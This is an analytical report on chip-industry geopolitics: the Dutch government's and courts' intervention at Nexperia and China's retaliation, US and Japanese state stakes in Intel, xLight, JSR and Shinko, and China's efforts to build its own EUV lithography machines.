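Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and controlling shareholder, became Nexperia's chief executive. From 2023, some of Nexperia's European managers began planning, with the economics ministry's support, to make the company less dependent on China. They wanted an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock-market listing. Zhang called the plans "unacceptable", according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

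American sanctions then made the conflict urgent. In December 2024 the Commerce Department put Wingtech on its Entity List, so companies need a licence to send it American technology. On 12 June 2025, US officials told the Dutch that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to be exempted from similar restrictions. At the end of September, the United States extended the restrictions to Nexperia and other subsidiaries at least 50% owned by a listed company.

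### The Dutch order and the court case

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. For one year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff without his approval, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). He could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's chip supply. He did not take ownership of Nexperia or run its factories, although many news reports suggested he did.

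In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Karremans wrote that Zhang was moving equipment, money, technology and patents to a foreign company he mostly owned. There were also plans to close or shrink the European factories and research sites once enough had moved. Karremans argued that without the order, Nexperia's European wafer production would soon have disappeared, leaving European industry dependent on China for these parts. His claim that Nexperia was the last producer of older kinds of chips in Europe was too strong, since Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Bosch also make them there. But few European companies make such simple parts in comparable numbers.

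The day after the order, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, to investigate the company. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and placed all but one of Wingtech's shares under an administrator. Wingtech still owned Nexperia but no longer controlled a majority of the votes.

Some of the evidence concerned orders to WingSkySemi, a wafer maker that Zhang had founded. He pressed Nexperia to order $200 million of wafers from it, although Nexperia needed only $70 to $80 million, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. The judges found that this "bordered on recklessness". Newspapers reported further plans, including cutting 40% of the European staff and transferring about 500 patent families to China. Those reports relied partly on anonymous sources, so they are weaker evidence than the court's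 findings.

On 11 February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. The court explained in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. It also saw signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting his colleagues and had stopped honouring agreements with the ministry. The court has not yet decided whether this amounted to mismanagement. It stressed that it was ruling on Nexperia's interests, not on whether the minister had been right to intervene.

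### China stops exports

China responded on 4 October 2025 by requiring export licences for everything Nexperia's Chinese plants shipped abroad. This gave China strong leverage because Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester but has them cut, packaged and tested mainly in Asia. About 70% of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan. The Dutch order prevented assets from leaving Europe but could not compel a plant in China to ship its products.

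Carmakers ran short within weeks. Techzine reported that a Volkswagen contains about 2,000 Nexperia chips, and a missing part worth a few cents can stop an assembly line. In early November the European carmakers' association warned that some manufacturers had only a few days' supply of chips. Karremans told parliament that some companies had stopped production. Such a part is simple for an engineer to replace, but the change takes time because the carmaker has to test the new part before using it.

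The Dutch side of Nexperia added to the shortage on 26 October, when it stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese managers had not paid for earlier deliveries. Those managers were by then selling only within China and only in yuan. Wingtech had reportedly told employees to ignore instructions from the Netherlands.

The United States and China agreed around 1 November that exports would resume, and China began granting exemptions. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill, but Nexperia still had to tell him when it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites.

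The suspension did not end the dispute, because Wingtech's main demand was to regain control of Nexperia, which the court had taken away and the minister could not restore. Beijing treated the order and the court case as a single Dutch action. Dutch officials insisted that the two were legally separate, although the state had joined the court proceedings to explain the order and the public interests involved.

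### Wingtech's case against the intervention

Wingtech considers the order an unprecedented and disproportionate "deprivation of property" without a legal basis. Its lawyers told the court that the intervention had "blindsided" the company, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. They also described Zhang as a successful entrepreneur dealing with difficult geopolitics. In January 2026 the company turned to arbitration under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands, seeking up to $8 billion from the Dutch state.

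Parts of this case are persuasive. Wingtech bought Nexperia openly, when the Netherlands had no law against it. After the American listing, any Chinese owner would have had good reason to move some production to China, where it could operate with less American interference. The supply crisis came after the Dutch intervention, and the court itself dated the rift between the Chinese and other divisions to after its measures.

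The argument is weaker where Zhang's private interests are involved. A parent company may reorganise its subsidiary, but Karremans accused Zhang of moving assets to a company outside the Nexperia group, which would have benefited neither Nexperia nor Wingtech's other shareholders. The oversized wafer order is the best public evidence for the accusation, because it would have sent Nexperia's money to Zhang's own business. Wingtech denies wrongdoing, and the investigators have not yet established how far the transfers had gone.

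The American role also remains in dispute. Karremans said that no other country had put pressure on him. Yet the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) listed an exemption from the American rule as one aim of the government's talks with China. The Dutch government may have acted on its own evidence about Zhang, but it knew that Washington also wanted him removed.

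The minister may not have needed the old law. The court suspended Zhang within about a week, and its measures have kept Wingtech from controlling Nexperia even since Karremans suspended his order. A court case alone, brought by the company's own directors, would have looked less like a state seizure, and China might have reacted more mildly. On 30 September, however, Karremans could not know how the judges would rule, and their task was to protect the company rather than Europe's chip supply. Some urgent step was reasonable, but he should have expected China to retaliate through the Dongguan plant, and carmakers had no time to build up stocks. He later admitted that he could have handled parts of the intervention better.

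### Two Nexperias

In 2026, each half of Nexperia worked to replace what the other had supplied. The Chinese unit had packaging plants but no longer received wafers from Europe, so it looked for Chinese suppliers. In March it began making small batches of transistors on 12-inch wafers. In August its chief executive announced that it had reached 12-inch mass production less than eleven months after the wafer cutoff, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026), a China Daily article.

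Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) more cautiously calls the July and August output "risk production", which means making chips in some quantity before the process is fully proven. The unit also reported delivering more than 40 billion chips in those eleven months. Nexperia as a whole used to ship over 100 billion parts a year. If 70% of them came from Dongguan, the plant would normally have shipped about 64 billion in eleven months, so the Chinese unit seems to have been operating well below its old level.

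The Chinese unit's new process may still be cheaper, because it uses 12-inch wafers, while Nexperia's European factories use 6-inch and 8-inch ones. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch wafer and wastes a smaller share of it at the edge. The unit reports 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips per wafer and has cut some prices. China already had 12-inch factories, including WingSkySemi's, so the unit did not have to start from scratch.

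The Dutch-led half had wafers but had lost its largest packaging plant. It has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring outside manufacturers. For a while, some carmakers reportedly bought wafers from Nexperia in Europe and sent them to its Chinese unit for packaging (Automotive Logistics, *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*).

The intervention has probably kept Nexperia's factories and research in Europe, as Karremans intended. It has also given the Chinese unit a reason to build its own supply chain faster. The unit expected its three main product lines to need no foreign factories by the end of 2026. Europe would then lose the influence over the Chinese plants that it has from supplying their wafers, although Karremans had defended his order partly as a way to keep the two sides dependent on each other.

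Wingtech has suffered heavily too. In the first nine months of 2026, it lost 623 million yuan and its revenue fell by 93% to 2.1 billion yuan. The sale of its phone-assembly business probably explains part of that fall, but Nexperia made up most of the remaining business.

### Courts in two countries

Each side has used the courts of its own country against the other:

| 2026 | Court | Step |
|---|---|---|
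| May | Dongguan | Wingtech sues Nexperia and its managers for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) |
| August | Dongguan | The court freezes 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment company ITEC |
| 2 November | Dongguan | The court issues an order that Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia from selling patents or other assets |
| 2 November | The Hague | The court bars Nexperia China from using in the EU a Chinese judgment that limits Nexperia's patent rights |
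| Early November | Amsterdam | Nexperia seeks $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies |
| 11 November | Amsterdam | The Enterprise Chamber orders Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia |

In the $2 billion case, Nexperia argues that the Chinese companies broke internal agreements and set up a competing supply chain. Wingtech rejected the allegations and the damages claim as one-sided assertions, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). In the Chinese case, Wingtech accuses Nexperia and its managers of carrying out discriminatory Dutch measures. It also demands an end to the Amsterdam investigation or, failing that, all the shares in Nexperia's main Dutch company free of charge.

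The November ruling from the Enterprise Chamber goes furthest. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court called Wingtech's conduct an "abuse of law" intended to weaken the court-appointed officials. The court gave Wingtech seven days to withdraw its demands about the investigation and the shares. It also barred Wingtech from obstructing Nexperia's financing, patent licences or partnerships, which reportedly include work with Tata Electronics of India and Polar Semiconductor of the United States. Most breaches carry a penalty of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total. The court rejected Nexperia's other requests.

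Wingtech will appeal the Dutch ruling, which it considers an attempt to stop lawsuits in another country and says has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). It also warned that anyone who helps to break the Chinese court's orders may be liable under Chinese law. A manager who works with both halves of Nexperia therefore could not obey both courts.

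In practice, each court can act against property in its own country. The Dongguan court has frozen Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. Wingtech's most valuable property in the Netherlands is its stake in Nexperia, so a Dutch creditor would probably pursue that stake if Wingtech refused to pay the fines. Even the full €300 million would be small compared with the $8 billion at which Wingtech values Nexperia.

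#### The search for investors

The November ruling also lets the court-appointed officials ask investors whether they would take a majority or a minority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech may not talk to those investors without the officials' consent. The officials deny that they want to expropriate Wingtech, and they are not currently preparing to sell a majority stake or divide Nexperia.

Wingtech gives a different account. In a stock-exchange filing a week before the ruling, it said the officials had proposed a "Two Circles" structure. Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies, while outside investors would take control of everything else and leave Wingtech with a minority stake. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation but remained willing to talk. The officials accused it of misrepresenting confidential discussions, without naming the proposal.

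Such a structure would free the Dutch-led half from the American rule on subsidiaries if Wingtech held less than 50% of it. The officials have warned that returning control to Wingtech could put Nexperia out of business because of export controls in several countries. Investors would still have to price a company that lacks its largest packaging plant, faces lawsuits in China and competes with a former sister company selling the same products for less. Wingtech would bear most of the loss from a low price, so its objection is understandable even if dividing the company turns out to be the best available solution.

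### What an earlier review could have achieved

A Dutch review in 2018 could have attached conditions to the purchase, while Wingtech still needed permission. Ordinary mitigation measures include the independent supervisory board that the managers wanted in 2023, limits on moving patents, and limits on contracts with the owner's other companies. Wingtech might well have accepted these terms to obtain Nexperia, but by 2023 Zhang already owned the company and could refuse. Techzine, citing the newspaper NRC, reported that the purchase went ahead in 2019 on the understanding that Nexperia's knowledge would stay in the Netherlands. No published condition made that understanding binding.

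Refusing the sale would have prevented the later fight over ownership, but not the dependence on the Dongguan plant, which was already packaging chips when NXP owned the business. A Dutch or American owner would have been just as exposed to a Chinese export ban, although Beijing would have had less reason to impose one. Reducing that risk would have required a government to ask for a second large packaging site outside China, and someone to pay for it. Neither NXP nor Wingtech was likely to pay voluntarily, because the business earns very little on each part.

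## Governments as shareholders: Intel, xLight and Japan's chip-material makers

A Dutch review could have set conditions on the sale of Nexperia but could not have paid for a second packaging site. Some governments now pay chip companies directly in exchange for shares. In August 2025 the United States agreed to acquire about 10% of Intel, and it has since arranged stakes in smaller companies, including xLight, which is developing a light source for EUV machines. Japan had already gone further through a state-backed investment company, which bought JSR, a maker of light-sensitive coatings for chipmaking, and led the purchase of Shinko Electric, which makes the small boards that processors sit on.

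A government that owns shares in a supplier can act before there is a foreign bid. It can keep a struggling supplier in business, and with enough votes it can stop the company from closing a plant or selling it to a domestic buyer, which CFIUS has no power to do. But shares cost money and carry only the rights that company law and the contract provide, while a review costs a government very little and can end in an order that every party must obey.

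A government can also get a stake through a foreign ownership review without paying for it. When President Trump let Nippon Steel buy US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share", a single share with vetoes over decisions such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. Nippon Steel agreed because it needed permission to buy. No foreign company was bidding for Intel, so the government had no purchase to approve, and it paid for a stake with much weaker rights.

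### Intel: a tenth of the shares and few rights

Intel is the main American company that makes advanced processors in its own plants. Its foundry business, which runs those plants and is trying to make chips for other companies too, lost about $13 billion in 2024. The US government had promised Intel grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. On 22 August 2025, the two agreed that the government would use the unpaid grant money to buy Intel shares instead.

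Intel (2025) told investors in a filing that the Commerce Department would pay up to $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million new shares, an average of $20.47 each when the market price was nearly $25. Of that money, $5.70 billion came from the factory grants and $3.17 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Intel put the stake at 9.9% in its press release.

A third party holds the Secure Enclave shares until Commerce pays for them. If Commerce does not pay the full amount, for any reason, the government gets half of the unpaid shares free and loses its claim to the other half. If Commerce paid nothing for the programme, it would still receive about 79 million shares, worth $1.6 billion at $20 each.

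| Subject | What the government received |
|---|---|
| Board and information | No board seat and no special access to information |
| Votes | A duty to vote for the board's nominees and proposals, with exceptions |
| Vetoes | None |
| Selling its shares | Not allowed for a year, and then only in offerings that banks spread among many investors |
| Warrants | The right to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 if Intel's holding in its foundry business falls below 51% within five years |

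The US government can vote as it likes on a proposal that would break the agreement, seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government, or seriously hinder Intel in meeting its obligations under the agreement. A foreign takeover might be such a proposal. But a tenth of the votes would rarely defeat it, so the government would have to rely on CFIUS, as it would without any shares.

The warrants are the only part of the stake aimed at keeping the factories under Intel's control, and they make a sale costly without forbidding it. If Intel sold control when its shares stood at $40, the government could make about $20 on each of 240.5 million shares, or $4.8 billion, at the expense of the other stockholders. That would discourage a sale to any buyer, including an American one. The warrants would not deter a sale if the shares fell below $20, and Intel would be under the most pressure to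 give up the foundry when its share price is low. The warrants expire in August 2030.

Conditions on the original grant may protect the factories better. Intel's 2024 grant agreement restricted changes of control at its manufacturing business if Intel separated it from the rest of the company. The share deal released Intel from many of its grant obligations, and Intel and Commerce amended the agreement on 27 August 2025, as Intel (2025) reported. The amendment dropped the construction milestones but kept limits on certain changes of control and on expansion in some countries, which Commerce could have had without buying shares.

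### Seven more companies

In July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent with seven companies for $874 million in research money. NIST, the Commerce agency that runs the research programme, lists the maximum amounts in *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*.

| Company | Up to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Optical links built in beside AI processors |
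| Kepler | $245 million | A new type of memory for AI |
| Multibeam | $140 million | Advanced packaging that joins stacked chips with thousands of wires |
| Extropic | $75 million | Chips that use natural heat fluctuations to compute |
| Thintronics | $50 million | Insulating layers for packages and chip wiring |
| OBSIDIA Semiconductors | $34 million | Detection of counterfeit or malicious parts |
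| Aeluma | $30 million | Large wafers for lasers and light detectors, made without indium phosphide |

Commerce will take a minority, non-controlling stake in each company. The letters still need further checks and approval before they become awards. The announcement does not state the size of the stakes or describe any voting, veto or transfer rights.

Most of these stakes are bets on future suppliers. The stake in Thintronics is the clearest attempt to ease an existing chokepoint, because one Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes nearly all the insulating film in today's processor boards. Aeluma could give American laser makers an alternative to the material used at Emcore's old factory. GlobalFoundries is already a large chip manufacturer, but Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has long owned most of it, so a small American stake does not change who controls it.

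*Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that Commerce had begun to consider offers of equity when setting the size of awards for factories and equipment. A company could therefore get a larger award because it was willing to issue shares, even if another company's product mattered more to the supply chain.

### xLight's free-electron laser

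xLight, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, wants to replace the tin plasma in ASML's light source with a free-electron laser. A particle accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through a row of magnets whose north and south poles alternate. The magnets make the electrons swing from side to side, and as they swing they give off light. The light in turn pushes the electrons into thin bunches that emit in step, which makes the beam far stronger. Without tin, there is no debris to foul the mirrors.

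The wavelength depends on the magnets and on the energy of the electrons:

λ = λᵤ ÷ (2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

Here λᵤ is the distance over which the magnet pattern repeats, γ is the electron's total energy divided by its rest energy, and K measures how strongly the magnets bend the beam. With λᵤ = 2 centimetres and K = 1, light of 13.5 nanometres requires a γ of about 1,050, or an electron energy of about 540 million electronvolts. Because the wavelength is inversely proportional to γ², about 2.6 times that energy would shorten it to 2 nanometres. xLight says it can reach that wavelength, according to *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026).

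The accelerator is too big to fit inside a lithography machine, so xLight would install it separately and guide its light to many machines at once. *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source* (van Gerven, 2025) puts the number at twenty or more. According to *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal* (Liang, 2026), the company presents this arrangement as a utility for the whole factory.

Lower electricity use is one attraction of free-electron lasers. TrendForce's *Musk Signals Interest in FEL-EUV for Terafab* (2026) cites an estimate that producing 1,000 watts of EUV light takes 4.4 megawatts of electricity with a plasma source and, in theory, 0.7 megawatts with a free-electron laser. Twenty machines at 1,000 watts each would use 14 megawatts instead of 88. But the article also gives the efficiency of plasma sources as about 0.1%, which works out at about 1 megawatt per 1,000 watts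 of light and would reduce the saving from 84% to about 30%.

Sharing a source also means that one failure can stop many machines, whereas a failure in one of ASML's current sources stops only one. If an accelerator supplying twenty machines fails, and each machine handles 220 wafers an hour, the factory loses 4,400 exposures an hour. A chipmaker would probably want a backup accelerator, which would use up part of the saving.

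xLight had raised $40 million from venture investors in 2025 before the government stepped in. On 1 December xLight (2025) announced a letter of intent for $150 million from the Commerce Department. The shares that Commerce was to receive could make it the largest shareholder, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Bowden (2025), in *Semiconductor Company xLight to Receive $150M in Federal Incentives*. The department made the award final on 2 June 2026. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) describes the prototype that xLight will build in Albany, New York, but gives no terms for the shares.

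Later that month xLight was in talks to raise another $350 million, with Boardman Bay Capital Management and Bain Capital expected to lead the round, Dina reported. That is more than twice the government's contribution. Selling new shares on that scale would reduce the government's percentage stake unless its contract protects it or it invests more, so it may not even remain the largest shareholder.

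### A light source without a machine

xLight plans to connect its prototype to an ASML machine and print wafers by 2028, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Ousted Intel CEO Gelsinger joins alternative EUV source technology developer*. Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel until December 2024, now chairs xLight. The plan depends on ASML, because a light source cannot print a chip without the mirrors, moving stages and control software of the machine around it. ASML was giving xLight only basic support in late 2025, van Gerven wrote.

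ASML had looked at free-electron lasers years earlier and rejected them. It chose plasma partly because it expected less downtime for maintenance, as it explains in *Our business strategy*. In September 2026 Shilov reported that ASML was staying with plasma and focusing on 1,000-watt sources. ASML had already demonstrated that power in San Diego, while xLight's first full prototype was still about two years away.

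ASML also has commercial reasons to refuse. It sells its own light source with every EUV machine, and adopting xLight's laser would give part of that business to a supplier whose failures could stop twenty of its machines at a time. xLight's plans for more power might still tempt ASML. xLight's slides show a third-generation source at 3,000 watts, and chipmakers could use the extra light for finer patterns that need a higher dose.

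Customers could put pressure on ASML, but they need its machines too. Elon Musk has publicly backed free-electron lasers for Terafab, his planned chip factory, but Terafab will reportedly get its first EUV machine from ASML in mid-2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*). Intel is another large EUV customer, but the US government's stake in it is passive and gives the government no right to make Intel ask for xLight's light.

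Shorter wavelengths would make xLight even more dependent on other companies. The layered coatings on Zeiss's mirrors reflect light only near 13.5 nanometres. At 2 nanometres, each pair of layers would have to be about 1 nanometre thick, or a few atoms, and the mirrors would reflect far less light. xLight would need new optics and a new machine to hold them, and Zeiss and ASML are best placed to develop them.

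The US government could therefore end up owning part of a working light source that no machine uses. Even if ASML adopts the laser, American control would increase only modestly, because US export law already covers the light source from San Diego. xLight would add American ownership, and perhaps cheaper and brighter light. Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, is attempting the far larger task of building a complete X-ray lithography machine to avoid dependence on ASML.

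A $150 million research award is still a reasonable gamble, because a light source that cut the cost of every advanced chip would be worth many times that. But the government should have sought ASML's cooperation before paying for the prototype. Washington had leverage, because ASML needs American export licences, American customers and its San Diego site.

### Japan buys two suppliers outright

The Japan Investment Corporation (JIC), which the Japanese state almost entirely owns, announced its offer for JSR in June 2023. JSR is one of the largest makers of photoresist, a light-sensitive coating. JIC offered ¥4,350 a share, or about ¥900 billion ($6.4 billion) in total. The offer opened in March 2024, and JSR left the stock exchange that June.

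JSR's management wanted the sale. Its chief executive, Eric Johnson, argued that too many Japanese materials companies were paying separately for similar research, and that JSR could invest and merge more freely without stockholders who expected quick returns. Japanese companies make roughly 90% of the world's photoresist, but JSR competes with Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm, so it is not a chokepoint supplier by itself. If JIC merged JSR with one of those rivals, as JIC's stated aim of consolidation implies, chipmakers would have fewer alternatives.

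In December 2023 JIC announced a second purchase, this time of Shinko Electric, together with Dai Nippon Printing and Mitsui Chemicals. Shinko makes package substrates, the dense circuit boards that connect a processor to the rest of a computer. The offer ran from February to March 2025 at ¥5,920 a share, or about ¥685 billion ($4.7 billion) in total. JIC planned to own 80% of Shinko, Dai Nippon Printing 15% and Mitsui Chemicals 5%. The buyers wanted to fund new generations of substrates and combine Shinko's skills with those of the two industrial partners.

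Fujitsu owned half of Shinko and wanted to sell. American private equity firms, including KKR and Bain Capital, had reportedly shown interest, so JIC's offer kept the company under Japanese ownership without the government having to block a foreign bid. Japan could have reviewed an American bid under its strict screening law, but a refusal would have left Fujitsu with a business it no longer wanted.

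The purchases still needed foreign approval even though they were made with state money. Both offers opened months late while JIC waited for competition authorities to approve them, including China's in the case of JSR. CFIUS also had jurisdiction over the JSR purchase because JSR owns Inpria, an Oregon company that makes EUV photoresist.

JIC's two purchases cost about $11 billion, compared with up to $8.9 billion for the American stake in Intel. JIC got far more control, since it can appoint directors, arrange mergers and refuse to sell. It would also bear most of the losses if the companies did badly. But ownership added little to Japan's power over exports. In 2019 Japan tightened export licensing for photoresist and two other chip materials bound for South Korea without owning any of the makers.

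JIC is an investment company and expects to sell its holdings eventually. When it does, Japan will need to find a buyer it trusts or rely on its screening law again.

### Objections to government stakes

Some of the sharpest critics of the Intel deal were Republicans. Senator Rand Paul asked whether government ownership of part of Intel would be a step toward socialism, and Senator Thom Tillis thought Intel would start to resemble a semi-state-owned company. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, supported the deal because he believes taxpayers deserve a return when a company profits from public money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick similarly argued that the Biden administration had promised Intel the money as a grant, whereas the public would now own part of the company in exchange.

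Lutnick's defence leaves out that the public gave up claw-back and profit-sharing rights on the $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received. Those terms, whose end Intel announced in its press release, had let the government recover money if Intel broke its promises and share in unexpectedly high profits. A profit for the Treasury doesn't make American chip production any more secure, though the new shares have been a good investment so far and traded well above the government's price by the end of 2025.

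Economists worry more about how a company behaves once the state owns part of it. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that Intel would make decisions for political reasons and that other companies might feel pressured to buy from it. The Hungarian economist János Kornai had earlier described companies as having a "soft budget constraint" when they expect the state to cover their losses and so have little reason to control costs. Grants can have the same effect, but a government that owns shares has an extra reason to rescue the company, since it would otherwise lose money on them.

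The government's stake in Intel is passive under the contract, as the administration argues, but a president can influence the company without any votes. Two weeks before the agreement, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. The two companies also agreed to develop chips together, so Nvidia had a business reason to invest, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had no part in the decision. Outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia also hoped to please the government, which licenses the company's exports to China.

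Japan's experience supports both sides. A predecessor of JIC took control of the struggling chipmaker Renesas in 2013, after KKR showed interest, and later sold its shares at a large profit. It also backed Japan Display, a phone-screen maker that lost money year after year. Political interference has also been a problem. In December 2018, nine of JIC's directors resigned after a dispute with the economy ministry over pay and the ministry's control of the fund.

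In the August 2025 filing, Intel described several risks to its other stockholders. The government bought below the market price, which diluted their holdings, and its stake might deter partners from future deals. Intel earned 76% of its 2024 revenue from customers outside the United States, and foreign governments might now subject the company to subsidy rules or other restrictions. Intel also warned that a court or Congress could find the deal unauthorised, and that the Commerce Department can change the terms on its own to comply with future federal law. The CHIPS Act provides for grants and loans, and critics doubt that it lets the department demand shares.

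The Commerce Department has a further conflict of interest because it sits on CFIUS and also administers export controls. If ASML offered to buy xLight at a high price, Commerce would help judge the security risk of a sale it stood to profit from. If it tightened export rules for chips, it might reduce the value of its own Intel shares. Congress could reduce the conflict by moving the shares to an agency with no part in either decision. It could also require future awards to give the government a veto over moving or selling the technology they fund, like the vetoes in the US Steel golden share. Such a veto would do more to keep a chokepoint supplier in the country than a small passive stake, and it would still work if the share price fell.

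## Ownership control, export controls and China's own lithography programme

A veto over moving xLight's technology abroad would not stop another country from developing its own EUV light source. China is trying to build a complete EUV machine, and public accounts of the project describe no purchase of a Western supplier. The project has relied on former ASML staff, second-hand parts and state support. Investment screening affects none of these, so restricting them would require other policy tools.

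### The Shenzhen prototype

Former ASML engineers completed an EUV prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus, but the prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor because the team failed to match ASML's compact design and built a much larger machine to get more power. By December 2025 the prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that it still had not made one by August 2026.

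Much of the Reuters account comes from two unnamed people who knew the project. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, later confirmed the effort in outline, saying in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026)). Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, which employ thousands of engineers.

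Reuters' sources said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. China began a recruitment drive for chip experts abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Recruiters preferred recently retired engineers born in China, because they knew the technology and had fewer professional ties to lose. Some received identity cards in false names and had to use them even with former colleagues.

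Foreign investment review does not cover a retired engineer's new job. ASML's contracts require former employees to keep its secrets, but European privacy law limits how closely the company can track them, and a Dutch contract is hard to enforce in Shenzhen. The American restrictions of October 2022 cover US citizens and residents, so they do not apply to most of ASML's staff in Veldhoven. The Dutch government is preparing to screen people who work with sensitive technology at "knowledge institutions", but screening new researchers would not catch someone who has already left ASML.

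The project gets many of its parts from older ASML machines bought on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies to hide the final buyer. Banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment, and Reuters found older ASML lithography equipment on a Chinese auction site as late as October 2025. Two sources said the prototype also contains export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk.

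The optics are the prototype's weakest part. An institute in Changchun managed to feed EUV light into the optical system, but the project has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. A foundation's statute prevents Zeiss from being sold, but that can't alone explain the difficulty, since Cymer's light-source technology was not for sale to China either. Mirrors seem harder to copy than a light source because so much of the skill lies in measuring and correcting each one.

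### A 15-watt light source

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up that grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts its output at more than 15 watts. The company's product page lists a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation, but the page may describe a different model from the one on display, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*.

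Exhibition staff estimated that 90% of the components were Chinese. The estimate is a poor measure of the source's independence, because the remaining 10% could include the parts that are hardest to replace. The American audit of ASML's EUV machine had the same weakness, because it measured parts by value rather than by how hard they were to replace.

ASML's current sources produce 600 watts, 40 times Langdao's 15. ASML was near that level in 2012, when its customers' 11-watt sources allowed seven wafers an hour. At the same rate, 15 watts would allow about nine, compared with 220 on a current machine. ASML dates its first 250-watt source, which was powerful enough for volume production, to 2018.

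Even this comparison may overstate Langdao's output. ASML reports the power that reaches the opening to the lithography machine, after losses at the collector mirror, but Langdao does not say where it measured. Its 15 watts from a 1,000-watt laser implies an efficiency of 1.5%. ASML's 2017 sources needed more than 20 kilowatts of laser power to deliver 200 watts, an efficiency of less than 1%. A two-year-old start-up is unlikely to be at least 50% more efficient than that, so Langdao's figure probably describes light close to the plasma. In ASML's source, only about a fifth of that light reached the machine. With similar losses, Langdao would deliver about 3 watts.

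Another Chinese team works under Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. It converted 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, more than half the efficiency of commercial sources, according to zhangxinyue (2025). The team used a solid-state laser instead of the carbon dioxide type that Trumpf builds for ASML. If the method works at high power, China will not need to copy Trumpf's laser. But a good conversion rate in an experiment is still far from a light source that produces hundreds of watts continuously.

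### When could a Chinese machine make AI chips?

Forecasts for Chinese EUV range from 2028 to the late 2030s, partly because they refer to different achievements. A machine that can make a few working chips in a laboratory may be useless in a factory. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) therefore predicts when chipmakers will use Chinese machines for large-scale commercial production. The specialists consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within the next decade.

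| Source of the date | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's goal, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao's exhibition staff | Mass production of its light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, cited by Low and colleagues | Pre-commercial EUV machines | 2030 |
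| Specialists consulted by Jo | A viable EUV machine | After about 2036 |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale commercial use of EUV | Late 2030s |

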